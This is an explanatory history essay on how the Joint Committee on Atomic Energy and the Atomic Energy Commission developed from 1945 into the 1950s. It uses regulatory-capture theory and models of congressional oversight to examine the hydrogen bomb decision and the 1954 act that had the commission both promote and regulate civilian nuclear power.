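# The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the Atomic Energy Commission: Capture of a Legislature and an Agency Together

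## The commission, the committee and the idea of capture

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran the US nuclear programme from January 1947 until January 1975. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Its five commissioners took over the laboratories and weapons plants of the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, and weapons remained their main work for some years. A new Atomic Energy Act widened the job in 1954 by letting private electricity companies own reactors. The AEC now had to both encourage those companies to adopt nuclear power and regulate the safety of their reactors, a combination known as a dual mandate.

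The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created by the same 1946 act, oversaw the AEC. Nine senators and nine representatives sat on it. It had exclusive jurisdiction, meaning that all bills on atomic energy, civilian or military, went to it. On most other subjects, several committees in each chamber have a claim to a bill, and the House and the Senate work on separate versions. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2004 study *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, it was the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to legislate, and it worked almost as a single-chamber legislature inside a two-chamber Congress.

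Opinion on the committee has always been divided. In 2004 the national commission on the September 11 attacks proposed it as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. But by the time the committee lost its powers in the 1970s, critics had come to see it and the AEC as partners in expanding nuclear power that no longer checked each other. Capture is a common word for this, though its meaning is narrower than the one the critics usually gave it.

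| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | The Atomic Energy Act creates the AEC and the Joint Committee |
| 1954 | A second Atomic Energy Act opens nuclear power to private companies under AEC licences |
| 1957 | The Price-Anderson Act limits the industry's liability for a nuclear accident |
| 1974 | Congress votes to divide the AEC |
| 1975 | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes over the AEC's regulatory work |
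| 1977 | Congress abolishes the Joint Committee |

### Oversight and money

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) defines oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, their programmes and the way they carry out policy. It includes hearings and less visible work, such as staff studies, agency reports and a member's telephone call to an official. In the same summer as the Atomic Energy Act, Congress passed a general law on its own organization that required committees to keep "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies in their field.

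Congress also controls agencies through money, in two steps described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (2012). An authorization is a law that creates or continues an agency or programme, and an appropriation is a separate law that funds it. An authorization provides no money on its own (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The AEC began with a permanent authorization, but from 1954 it needed a new law for each construction project, and by 1963 for everything it did. The Joint Committee wrote those laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the appropriations committees, which controlled the money, were the only other committees in Congress with any say over the AEC for most of the period.

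A venue, in political science, is an institution with the authority to decide an issue, such as a committee, an agency, a court or a state government. A group that fails in one venue can try another, if there is one. The Joint Committee's exclusive jurisdiction left critics of the AEC with very few venues inside Congress.

### What can go wrong in a power reactor

A few facts of physics were central to the disputes between the AEC and its critics. A reactor splits uranium nuclei in a chain reaction and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. The fragments, called fission products, stay in the fuel and are intensely radioactive. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, but they cannot stop the fission products from decaying. This decay produces heat equal to roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power at shutdown and still around 1 per cent some hours later.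 In a large plant, the heat at shutdown is about 200 megawatts.

Cooling water must carry heat away from a reactor's core. If a main pipe breaks and the water escapes, which is called a loss-of-coolant accident, emergency systems must get water back into the core. If these fail, the metal tubes around the fuel overheat and burst, the core melts, and molten fuel may eat through the steel vessel that holds it. The last barrier is the containment building, a shell of steel or reinforced concrete around the whole reactor. A power reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb; the danger is that a breach of containment would let fission products drift over the surrounding population.

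### Capture, and two things that resemble it

The political scientist Marver Bernstein gave the idea of capture its classic form in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He thought that regulatory commissions pass through a life cycle. Public anger at some abuse leads to a new commission, which is combative at first. Then the public loses interest while the regulated firms stay attentive. The commission now deals with hardly anyone else and gradually comes to see the industry's problems as its own.

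Bernstein quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the railroads' regulator. Olney wrote that such a commission would incline more to "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have repeated the line ever since. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter contains only an interested party's prediction and is not evidence of what the regulator later did.

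Where Bernstein's commissions start out honest and decay, the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), put the industry there from the beginning. As a rule, he argued, an industry acquires regulation because it wants it, and the regulation then operates mainly for that industry's benefit. He listed what an industry might seek from the state: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Of these he expected barriers to be the favourite, since newcomers can claim a share of a cash subsidy. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, had not admitted one new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. (The words "regulatory capture" appear nowhere in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, remark.)

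Who gained from a regulation is not a sound guide to its purpose, although Stigler was willing to infer one from the other. Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners is almost certain to succeed. An industry can also profit from an agency's mistakes, or from a policy that serves the public well. Reactor manufacturers plainly gained from what the AEC and the Joint Committee did, but that alone does not show that the policies were meant to benefit them.

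Their own definition has more parts. Regulation is captured when it moves, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated industry, and when the industry's own intent and action move it there. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to

- state what the public interest required, in terms specific enough that evidence or argument could prove them wrong;
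- show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest;
- show that the industry meant to bring about the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss draw two further distinctions that bear on the AEC. Capture is weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace the agency. Capture can also take the form of slack rules and feeble enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. The complaint against the AEC was mostly of this kind. Its critics wanted stricter safety requirements, and barriers to new competitors, Stigler's main concern, were hardly an issue.

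The first step of the test is hard to apply to nuclear power. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one way to define the public interest is to look at the statutes Congress has passed. But the 1954 statute required the AEC to promote nuclear power as well as to make it safe. An agency that hurried reactors along could therefore claim to be doing what the law required, and anyone alleging capture would have to ask whether industry had shaped the law itself. The definition of capture allows for that, since it covers legislatures as well as agencies.

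The requirement to show intent and action is even harder to meet. Carpenter and Moss find such proof elusive even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they regard as probably the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture. They concede that such a high standard may cause scholars to miss real cases. Failing to prove capture at the AEC would therefore be fairly weak evidence that none occurred.

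A committee and an agency can favour an industry without any pressure from it. Green and Rosenthal, who published the main early study of the Joint Committee in 1961, saw its essence in its "positive sense of mission". In the Congressional Research Service's summary, its members believed in nuclear power, had definite objectives for it and worked to see them carried out. In a shared promotional mission of this kind, the committee and the agency are both committed to expanding a technology, whether or not industry has asked for it. From outside, the results may look just like capture, with generous programmes and impatience toward objectors. The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Limits on lobbying, or on officials who leave for jobs in industry, can weaken a firm's hold on its regulator, but they do nothing about a senator who wants reactors built because he thinks the country needs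 them.

A subgovernment, by contrast, is a small, stable group of legislators, officials and interested firms that makes policy in one field. It faces little outside interference, so its members seldom hear that they are wrong. The term refers to who takes part in decisions, not to who persuaded whom. An industry may create a subgovernment, or one may form around officials who recruited the industry to their cause.

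### How a legislature finds out

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for Congress to learn of an agency's failures, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of the agency's activities on its own initiative, to detect and discourage violations of congressional goals. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list the methods (reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, going into the field and holding hearings) and describe them as costly.

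In fire-alarm oversight, Congress relies on outsiders to monitor agencies. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and organized groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from the law, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of veterans' hospitals in 2014, when news organizations and the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general reported long waits for care and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed legislation.

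Both methods depend on conditions that atomic energy did not easily meet. A patrol finds only what the committee can see and cares to look for. An alarm requires outsiders who know enough to raise it, and much of the knowledge in this field was secret by law. It also requires someone willing to respond.

Scholars have long disagreed about how far oversight can make up for an agency's superior knowledge. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that expects expert officials to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegating power means giving it away, and another that believes oversight is enough to prevent this. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that whether an agency's infraction leads to oversight also depends on how the preferences of Congress, the responsible committee and the agency align. Committees hold the hearings,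 but only Congress as a whole can punish an agency that persists, which encourages committees to pass over some infractions that Congress might have preferred to investigate.

The claim to examine against the nuclear record is that a legislature can correct a captured agency only if its information and aims are independent of the agency's. The same should hold for an agency that is merely devoted to its mission. The 1946 act obliged the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee used this right with a vigour that, according to the Congressional Research Service, arguably has no equivalent today. A committee at arm's length would have known much less, which is a respectable argument against the claim. But information from the agency under review, however plentiful, omits whatever the agency itself has overlooked.

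### An illustration: two reviewers

The numbers here are invented and are not estimates for the AEC or the Joint Committee. Suppose that a reactor design contains 100 hazards and that two reviewers examine it, each of whom misses 30. If their errors are unrelated, the second reviewer will catch 70 per cent of what the first let through, and only 9 hazards get past them both:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

Now let the two work from the same documents and share the same wish to see the reactor built. They will tend to overlook the same things. If *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share of hazards that both miss is

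0.09 + 0.21*r*

When the correlation *r* is one half, the figure is 19.5 per cent, more than double that for independent reviewers. As *r* approaches 1, the figure approaches 30 per cent, at which point the second review adds nothing to the first.

Each reviewer still finds 70 hazards in 100, so an inspector who tested them separately would notice no decline in competence. The overlap in what they miss need not come from ignorance, since a reviewer who sees a hazard but keeps quiet for the sake of the project has in effect missed it. Adding a third reviewer with the same papers and loyalties would still leave about 30 hazards missed, but one who was equally skilled and had separate sources and no stake in the project would reduce that to about 9.

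## 1945–1953: Congress creates the two bodies, and the committee presses for expansion

### The War Department's bill and McMahon's

On 6 September 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, introduced a rudimentary atomic energy bill that attracted little notice. The same day, Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan, proposed a joint committee of both houses to study the subject. The Senate agreed to Vandenberg's plan without debate, but the House never acted on it. President Truman's allies there preferred to keep atomic energy in the existing committees, which Democrats controlled.

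The administration had its own bill, which the War Department wrote and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced at the start of October. The May-Johnson bill would have given a commission sweeping powers over atomic research and materials, with a strong administrator who could be a serving military officer. The House sent it to the Committee on Military Affairs, where the War Department had allies. Several senators objected to sending it to their own military affairs committee, arguing that this would mark atomic energy as only a weapon of war. McMahon used the dispute to persuade the Senate, with Vandenberg's support, to create a special committee on atomic energy, and he became its chairman although he was a freshman. Unusually for a temporary committee, it could report legislation.

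Scientists from the Manhattan Project, especially those in Chicago, then attacked the May-Johnson bill's secrecy rules, under which a breach could bring ten years in prison. They also suspected that the army would run the programme through the administrator. Meanwhile, the White House noticed how far the bill limited the President's power to dismiss the people in charge. According to historians cited by the Congressional Research Service, Truman "privately withdrew his endorsement" soon after the House committee approved the bill in November.

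On 20 December McMahon introduced a rival bill that provided for five full-time civilian commissioners, whom the President could remove, and a joint committee of Congress to oversee them. He presented the contest as one between civilian and military control, although the May-Johnson bill had also provided, at least formally, for civilian control. After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, Congress changed the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information into one on its "control". The new section created a category called restricted data, which made information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June. The House rejected a motion to send it back to the Military Affairs Committee, then passed it on 20 July by more than three to one. Truman signed it on 1 August.

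Hardly anyone in the Senate or House debate discussed the joint committee. Senators talked mostly about patents and commercial uses. Representatives worried that the AEC would shut private enterprise out of the new technology, and some doubted that it could keep the nation's secrets. Congress's reasons for creating the committee therefore have to be inferred from scattered remarks and the circumstances.

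Representative Clare Boothe Luce of Connecticut said that many members disliked the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" the bill gave to five commissioners, but feared for national security without it. A joint committee with unusual powers of its own may have made the commission's powers easier to accept. In 1946 Congress was also trying to strengthen itself more generally against the presidency, and it had a wartime precedent for handling atomic secrets. During the war the government had hidden the Manhattan Project's money in several agencies' budgets, and only the chairmen of the appropriations and military affairs committees in the two houses had reviewed the requests. Green and Rosenthal suggest that the success of this informal committee of four may have influenced the act's drafters.

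McMahon gave the fullest explanation in a statement for the *Congressional Record*. He wrote that Congress needed a way to monitor the AEC so that it could help the agency with new legislation, judge its performance and change its powers if necessary. He evidently meant the committee to check the agency as well as help it, but he did not discuss what the committee should do if the two tasks conflicted.

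### The committee's powers

The act's provisions on the committee were brief. No more than five of the nine members from each chamber could belong to one party. The drafters left open whether a senator or a representative should take the chair, how the committee should handle nominations to the AEC, and how it should report a bill to two chambers at once. The Congressional Research Service concludes that personalities and circumstances, rather than any plan by Congress, made the committee one of the most powerful in congressional history. Several of its powers nevertheless date from 1946.

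Exclusive jurisdiction allowed the committee to rewrite a proposal or let it die before the rest of Congress considered it, and the sponsor could not take it to a friendlier committee.

The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" without waiting to be asked. Most committees have to request information from an agency, which requires some idea of what to ask about. The committee insisted on hearing about matters while they were still pending, so it could influence decisions before the AEC made them. Congress had also put the duty in a statute, which gave it the force of law. The AEC might have ignored a mere resolution.

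Other committees of the House and Senate had no access to restricted data, and Senator Stuart Symington was still complaining about this in the 1970s. The Joint Committee could hear secret testimony, settle on a programme and ask for votes from colleagues who could not check what it told them.

The committee could also use the "services, information, facilities and personnel" of government departments, including the AEC, which it oversaw. Green and Rosenthal thought this helped make it a "legislative-administrative hybrid". They also thought executive privilege, a President's claim to be able to withhold internal information from Congress, had become almost meaningless in the committee's dealings with the AEC. An article in Power Magazine, a trade journal, calls the arrangement a major mistake that blurred the line between the legislative and executive branches. Experts borrowed from the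 AEC were unlikely to point out what the agency had missed.

The committee's own staff averaged about 20, while the general law on congressional organization allowed most standing committees four professionals and six clerks. It could hire whatever experts it considered necessary and set their salaries. In principle, it could therefore reach its own judgements.

Recruiting members was easy because a seat did not count against the Senate's limits on committee assignments, and nobody had to give up another committee to take it. Green and Rosenthal called this a "buyer's market". The leaders of both houses picked senior people, and the members stayed. Chet Holifield of California and Melvin Price of Illinois joined at the beginning and were still there in 1974. The committee rarely split along regional lines, since its members came from every region, but Green and Rosenthal expected each member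 to make sure his own state did not lose out when the AEC awarded contracts.

In 1951 the Senate let up to three of the Joint Committee's senators sit with its Appropriations Committee whenever that committee took up the atomic energy budget. They could now defend during appropriations what they had already supported in the Joint Committee. Despite repeated requests, the House refused to give its members of the Joint Committee the same arrangement. Observers said the House Appropriations Committee regarded the Joint Committee as an "irresponsible newcomer", and relations between the two remained stormy.

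In 1951 the committee gained its first legislative veto, a procedure by which Congress, or part of it, can block an executive action without passing a law. The AEC could not exchange restricted data with another country until its proposal had been before the committee for 30 days while Congress was in session. Congress later added similar waiting periods for other decisions, including long-term contracts for electricity and the prices that the AEC guaranteed for plutonium (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974). The committee could waive many of these periods by a written resolution, so the AEC had to ask the committee for a waiver if it wanted to act sooner.

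A waiting period gave the committee time to object, though it did not in itself forbid anything, and the AEC needed the committee's goodwill for its legislation. From 1958, Congress had a stronger form of veto over some military agreements with allies, which it could cancel within 60 days by a concurrent resolution, passed by both houses but not signed by the President. Other committees had legislative vetoes too, but Green and Rosenthal found none that covered so many of an agency's decisions. The committee often got its way through the threat alone. In 1983, in *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court held vetoes by resolution of one or both houses unconstitutional.

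### How a bill reached the floor

The combined effect of these powers is clearest in the usual course of a bill, such as the one the committee wrote every year from 1955 to authorize the AEC's construction projects. The administration sent its proposal to Congress, and the committee's chairman and its senior member from the other chamber introduced it on the same day, one in the House and one in the Senate. Both versions then went to the same 18 members of the joint committee.

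They hold one set of hearings, partly in secret, with the AEC as the main witness. By this stage the committee and the agency have usually settled most of their differences in private. The committee then votes as a single body. If everyone is present, ten votes carry a motion. The ten need not include a majority from each chamber, so in theory nine representatives and one senator could outvote the other eight senators. Members try hard to produce a report they can all sign. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member from California, said in 1960 that members published separate views only when they had a fairly fundamental difference of philosophy.

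The committee then sent a new text to both houses, with identical reports, either at once or within a few days. Floor amendments were rare. The chamber that voted second normally adopted the first one's bill, or the two exchanged a few small amendments. If they still disagreed, they appointed a conference committee, whose members came from the Joint Committee, so the Joint Committee in effect negotiated with itself. This was seldom necessary. According to the Congressional Research Service, only four of the annual authorization bills went to conference between 1958 and 1977.

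On atomic energy, members of both houses usually saw a single proposal that the agency had already accepted and no rival committee had examined. With an ordinary bill, an objector who fails in the House can try again in the Senate, and a conference can choose between two different versions. Working from one proposal saved a great deal of time, but if the joint committee's 18 members had overlooked something, only the appropriations committees could still notice it, and they were mainly interested in cost.

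### 1947–1949: secrets and accounts

Green and Rosenthal describe the committee as relatively passive in its first three years. That is fair with respect to policy, but the members were not idle. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* (1969), the second volume of the AEC's official history, covers these years in detail. Hewlett was the AEC's chief historian and had access to classified files, but by his own account AEC officials could have his volumes modified, so the book's favorable accounts of the commissioners call for some caution.

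Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican, chaired the committee in 1947 and 1948, when its main interest was security. By the end of 1947 it had 14 staff, led by two former intelligence officers. Its first report to Congress dealt with guards, visitors, documents and, above all, the reliability of AEC employees.

The Joint Committee's monopoly had limits even then. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists, accused the physicist Edward Condon of being a weak link in atomic security. Condon headed the National Bureau of Standards, which did some work for the AEC. The Joint Committee refused to follow the House committee's lead without evidence. Truman then ordered the executive branch to withhold personnel records from Congress, which cut the Joint Committee off from the AEC's files too. The AEC had tried to get its overseers an exemption from the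 President's order. "We got a bloody nose trying to get this exception," the commissioner Sumner Pike told the committee, as Hewlett and Duncan relate. Within a month David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, had worked out a procedure with the Attorney General that restored the committee's access.

The committee returned such favours when money was at stake. In 1948 Lilienthal told its members that if the AEC could not rely on them, it was in "a quite impossible situation". That June, Representative Richard Wigglesworth accused the AEC of lavish spending. Holifield replied in the House that he had attended every committee session at which the AEC had appeared and had never heard a charge of general extravagance. Two Republican members of the committee were more inclined to agree with Wigglesworth. During another budget dispute, the committee had to keep the Senate in session until dawn to secure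 a compromise that suited the AEC.

This friendship did not prevent a bitter inquiry in 1949. Democrats had regained control of Congress and McMahon was chairman again, with Hickenlooper as the senior Republican. The AEC faced several embarrassments that spring. The cost estimate for one set of buildings at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, had risen from nearly $9 million to more than $20 million. A student who openly belonged to the Communist Party had won an AEC fellowship. A bottle containing 289 grams of uranium had disappeared from the Argonne laboratory near Chicago. Employees noticed the loss on 7 February, but the AEC did not tell McMahon until 27 April.

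On 22 May Hickenlooper demanded Lilienthal's resignation for "incredible mismanagement". Lilienthal challenged the committee to examine his whole record, and the hearings lasted from late May until 25 August. Hickenlooper raised staff turnover, emergency security clearances and the Hanford overrun. AEC officials testified that they had recovered most of the uranium and that nobody had stolen any, although a little over four grams and the bottle were still missing.

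The majority cleared the AEC in an 87-page report. They praised the growing weapons stockpile and the successful bomb tests of 1948, and blamed the overrun partly on the novelty of the partnership between government and industry. In a three-page dissent, Hickenlooper found loose security, weak management and too little progress on weapons.

The inquiry is evidence that the committee was not always in league with the AEC. Hickenlooper had a motive to embarrass the agency, and he used his large staff and legal right to information against it in front of the press for an entire summer. But both sides judged the AEC by its output and by how well it kept its secrets. In Hewlett and Duncan's account, nobody argued that the programme was too large or moving too quickly.

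The Joint Committee also lacked final authority over the fellowships. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, who chaired an appropriations subcommittee, wanted loyalty conditions for the students and could write them into the law that funded the fellowships. Lilienthal won the verdict but was exhausted by the end of the summer, and Hewlett and Duncan describe the AEC as "confused and cautious".

### After the Soviet test

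On 3 September 1949 the US Air Force learned that one of its weather aircraft had collected radioactive particles over the North Pacific. By 19 September a panel of scientists had concluded that the particles came from a Soviet atomic bomb. Truman delayed the announcement because of other crises, including the devaluation of the pound, and the AEC could not tell the Joint Committee without his permission. McMahon heard on 22 September, and most other members heard the next morning, shortly before the public. By then some 300 people in the government and the laboratories had known for days. The President could evidently still suspend the committee's right to be "currently" informed.

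The members were shocked, and a few spoke vaguely of military reprisals. Hewlett and Duncan report that when thunder shook the hearing room, somebody cried out, "My God, that must be Number Two!"

Lilienthal gave the committee a restrained response on 28 September. The AEC would speed up what it was already planning, which meant up to $30 million for a reactor's waterworks at Hanford and up to $350 million for another uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. He said it would help if Congress repealed a rule that barred construction until the AEC had accurate estimates of the total cost. Few members seemed to think the rule mattered. McMahon did not believe that speeding up existing plans was enough. He read out a letter he had sent to the Secretary of Defense in July, before the Soviet test, in which he treated strategic bombing with nuclear weapons as the country's first line of defence.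 On that basis, he was prepared to argue that the United States could never have enough atomic bombs.

Much of this thinking came from William Borden, the committee's staff director, whose report McMahon read to the AEC the next morning. Borden pointed out that since the war the country had spent no more than a thirtieth of its military budget on nuclear weapons. He wanted substantially higher production and a concerted effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which a nuclear-powered aeroplane would carry. The bomb would draw its energy from the fusion of light nuclei and could be far more powerful than any existing weapon. Borden had to guess at the assumptions behind the existing production goals because, three years after the act, the committee still had no access to information about the weapons stockpile, including its size.

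The AEC was much less sure about the hydrogen bomb, known in the programme as the Super. Its staff told the committee that nobody yet knew how to ignite the reaction, and that the weapon might be too heavy for any aircraft. But on 10 October the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, who had come to Washington to promote the Super, had lunch with McMahon and Carl Hinshaw, another member of the committee. All four left more convinced of the case for it. That afternoon the two physicists saw Lilienthal, who found their enthusiasm distasteful. A week later McMahon asked the AEC for a special report on the weapon. At the end of the month three members of the committee went to Los Alamos, where the physicist Edward Teller, the weapon's leading advocate, was waiting for them.

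This dismayed Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who now chaired the General Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that advised the AEC. On 21 October he wrote to a colleague that the Joint Committee had been looking for something to chew on since the announcement and had found it: "We must have a super, and we must have it fast."

His panel met on the last weekend of the month. It favoured some expansion, including more fissionable material, tactical weapons and a new type of production reactor. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but it advised against an all-out programme. The weapon's size had no limit in principle, and the panel expected that using it would mean exterminating civilian populations. Six members, including Oppenheimer, called it "a weapon of genocide" and wanted the United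 States to renounce it unconditionally. Two others, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting all nations to join a pledge not to build it.

Truman decided in favour of the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. It is hard to establish how far the Joint Committee was responsible. The committee clearly mattered, since Hewlett and Duncan describe a "military-Congressional alliance" in the preceding months, but the idea also had support inside the AEC. By 30 September 1949 the commissioner Lewis Strauss was drafting a memorandum for a "quantum jump" in weapons, and he soon reached Truman through the secretary of the National Security Council. Before McMahon had met the physicists from Berkeley, Truman already wanted Strauss to force the issue up to the White House. The larger production programme had not begun with the committee either. The Defense Department had supplied the case for it, and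 when Truman approved it in October, he disappointed McMahon by making the AEC start with $30 million from existing funds.

Later accounts gave the committee more credit than this. The political scientist H. L. Nieburg wrote in 1962 that people credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, nearly all developments in civilian nuclear power, and saving the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, from hostile senior navy officers. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who led the *Nautilus* project, had the committee's support, and by the 1970s critics were complaining about his influence over its staff. The committee itself claimed more modestly to have "expedited and supported" both naval propulsion and the hydrogen bomb. Both accounts describe the committee as pushing for expansion, but neither is strong evidence that the projects would have failed without it, because Nieburg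 was reporting a reputation and the committee was advertising its achievements.

The committee's conduct in 1949 complicates the idea that better information would have produced better oversight. It had its own staff report, heard from officers and physicists who disagreed with Lilienthal, and had taken testimony from Oppenheimer that April, so it did not depend on the AEC's leaders for its view of the Super. But most of these people belonged to the same programme, and the committee was most receptive to those who wanted the programme to grow.

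### A sense of mission before there was an industry

Green and Rosenthal date the change in the committee's role to late 1949, when it moved from passivity to what they call vigorous leadership and generally "encouraged and exhorted the willing but cautious AEC to expand programs". McMahon led it until his death in July 1952. In 1953 Sterling Cole of New York became the first House member to chair it. In Green and Rosenthal's third period, from 1955 to 1958, the committee clashed sharply with the Eisenhower administration and began making policy in its own right. In the last, from 1958 to 1960, it consolidated its position with little opposition.

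These findings appeared in a 1961 report whose subtitle called the committee a study in the "fusion" of government power. *Government of the Atom* (Green and Rosenthal, 1963) used the subtitle "the integration of powers". Both phrases draw attention to the committee's structure, but Green and Rosenthal thought its greatest departure from tradition was its "positive sense of mission", rather than the joining of House and Senate in one body. The chronology supports them. The committee had most of its formal powers in 1947 but for nearly three years did little with them to shape policy. It began to lead after the Soviet test, without having gained any important new power. The first legislative veto and the seats on Senate Appropriations came only in 1951. But the committee had acquired a goal that its members could agree on, even after quarrelling all summer over Lilienthal's management.

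The people who pressed the committee for a bigger programme in the autumn of 1949 were scientists and its own staff director. The goal cannot have come from a nuclear power industry, because there was none. Until 1954 the law required the government to own fissionable material and the plants that made it, and no electricity company owned a reactor. The AEC did have large industrial contractors. One of them, General Electric, ran Hanford and took part in the events of 1949, but Hewlett and Duncan's account of those events mentions it as a firm that had to explain a cost overrun.

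## 1954–1960: One agency to promote and regulate civilian nuclear power

### How the 1954 act came about

Private companies took an interest in reactors several years before the law let them own any. In 1950 Charles Thomas of Monsanto, a chemical company, proposed that the company build reactors at its own expense to produce electricity and to make plutonium that it would sell to the government for weapons. In 1951 the AEC responded to this and similar offers by giving some companies' engineers security clearances and letting them study its reactor data. In June 1953 the Joint Committee opened a month of public hearings on private nuclear power. Most of the more than 50 witnesses thought the technology could not develop without government help.

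*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) attributes the hurry to develop civilian nuclear power to international rivalry rather than a need for electricity. Conventional fuels were plentiful, and a presidential commission had suggested in 1952 that shortages might become serious in 1975 at the earliest. AEC commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would gravitate toward it. Chet Holifield said that the United States would "not take second place in the contest". Mazuzan and Walker were historians at the AEC's successor, the NRC, but write that it placed no restrictions on them.

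President Eisenhower asked Congress in February 1954 to end the government's monopoly, and the AEC sent over two draft bills. Sterling Cole, the Joint Committee's chairman, refused to introduce them because he thought they gave the President too much authority. He and Bourke Hickenlooper wrote their own bill with two committee staff members, who took the licensing provisions almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934. The committee then went through the bill line by line for about five weeks.

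Industry did not get everything it wanted. Companies generally supported the AEC's proposal to let them own nuclear fuel as well as reactors, but the committee insisted that the government own the fuel. It believed Congress would never let private firms own material that could make a bomb. On patents, the AEC worried more than the committee about the power of large firms. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb as a commissioner and returned as the AEC's chairman in 1953, wanted companies to share patents they had developed under government contract. He argued that a few existing contractors could otherwise monopolize the new industry. Congress required such sharing for five years.

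Opponents in Congress still feared that private monopolies would shut out publicly owned electricity suppliers. On 13 August the Senate voted 48 to 41 to reject a text negotiated with the House, according to *Key Vote 83rd Congress > Senate > Vote 242* in Voteview's database of congressional roll calls. Congress passed a revised text later that month, and Eisenhower signed it on 30 August.

### The dual mandate in law

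The act allowed companies to own and operate reactors under licence, while the AEC lent them the fuel. It required the AEC to encourage "widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" for peaceful purposes, "to the maximum extent consistent with" national security and "the health and safety of the public". On a strict reading, the AEC could not promote atomic energy in ways that endangered the public. But the act left the AEC to decide what counted as a danger, and Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of the point in the legislative record. The House and Senate reports included an assurance that wider participation need not endanger anyone.

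The AEC could issue two classes of reactor licence. It could issue a commercial licence, under section 103, only after finding that a type of reactor was of "practical value". The AEC and the Joint Committee took this to mean that the reactor could compete on cost with other sources of energy, and none yet could. Every early power reactor therefore came under section 104, which covered research and demonstration. That section required the AEC to impose as little regulation as public health and safety allowed, even though these were the designs with which engineers had the least experience.

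Licensing had two steps. A company first applied for a construction permit, with a report on the hazards of its reactor and site. After building the plant, usually several years later, it submitted a final hazards report and applied for a licence to load fuel and operate. The AEC's rules allowed a conditional permit when some technical information was missing, if the staff had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build a safe plant and would supply the rest. Kenneth Fields, the AEC's general manager, told the Joint Committee in 1956 that probably all the demonstration power reactors would need conditional permits.

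This made sense for a technology that was still changing, because nobody could have answered every question before building anything. It also postponed the hardest safety questions until the company had spent most of its money. If the AEC had refused an operating licence at that stage, it would have left a plant idle and damaged the industry it was supposed to encourage.

In 1954, members of the Joint Committee considered separate agencies for promotion and regulation but had practical reasons for keeping one. Few people understood reactors, and two agencies would have competed for those who did. A separate regulator might also have worked against the developers before there was an industry to regulate. The second reason depends on the assumption that a regulator should not obstruct developers, which critics of the AEC later attacked.

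### The regulators inside the agency

All five commissioners were responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. In a discussion of the new rules in early 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby said he feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Mazuzan and Walker report that this fear was widespread in the AEC.

While the government still owned every reactor, the AEC had no central regulatory office. It relied on a panel of outside experts, which the physicist Edward Teller chaired for its first six years. The panel asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show how they would prevent it, then tried to think of a worse one. Teller recalled that friends called the panel the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". In 1953 the AEC merged it with a second panel to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards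 (ACRS), whose members were part-time consultants.

The AEC gave the job of building a regulatory staff to Harold Price, one of its lawyers. His new Division of Civilian Application licensed companies and also helped them enter the field, and one of its branches did both. The paper that proposed the division mentioned safety only once, in a list of things to consider when reviewing an application. A separate group for evaluating hazards soon joined the division. The group started with a reactor engineer, a reactor physicist and two secretaries, and had 14 professionals within a year.

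Each application for a power reactor received two safety reviews, one from this staff and one from the ACRS. The reviewers had different employers but were not always independent. From late summer 1956 to mid-1957, C. Rogers McCullough oversaw hazards evaluation as deputy director while still chairing the ACRS, which worried some ACRS members. He was on leave from Monsanto, one of the companies that had studied reactors for the AEC.

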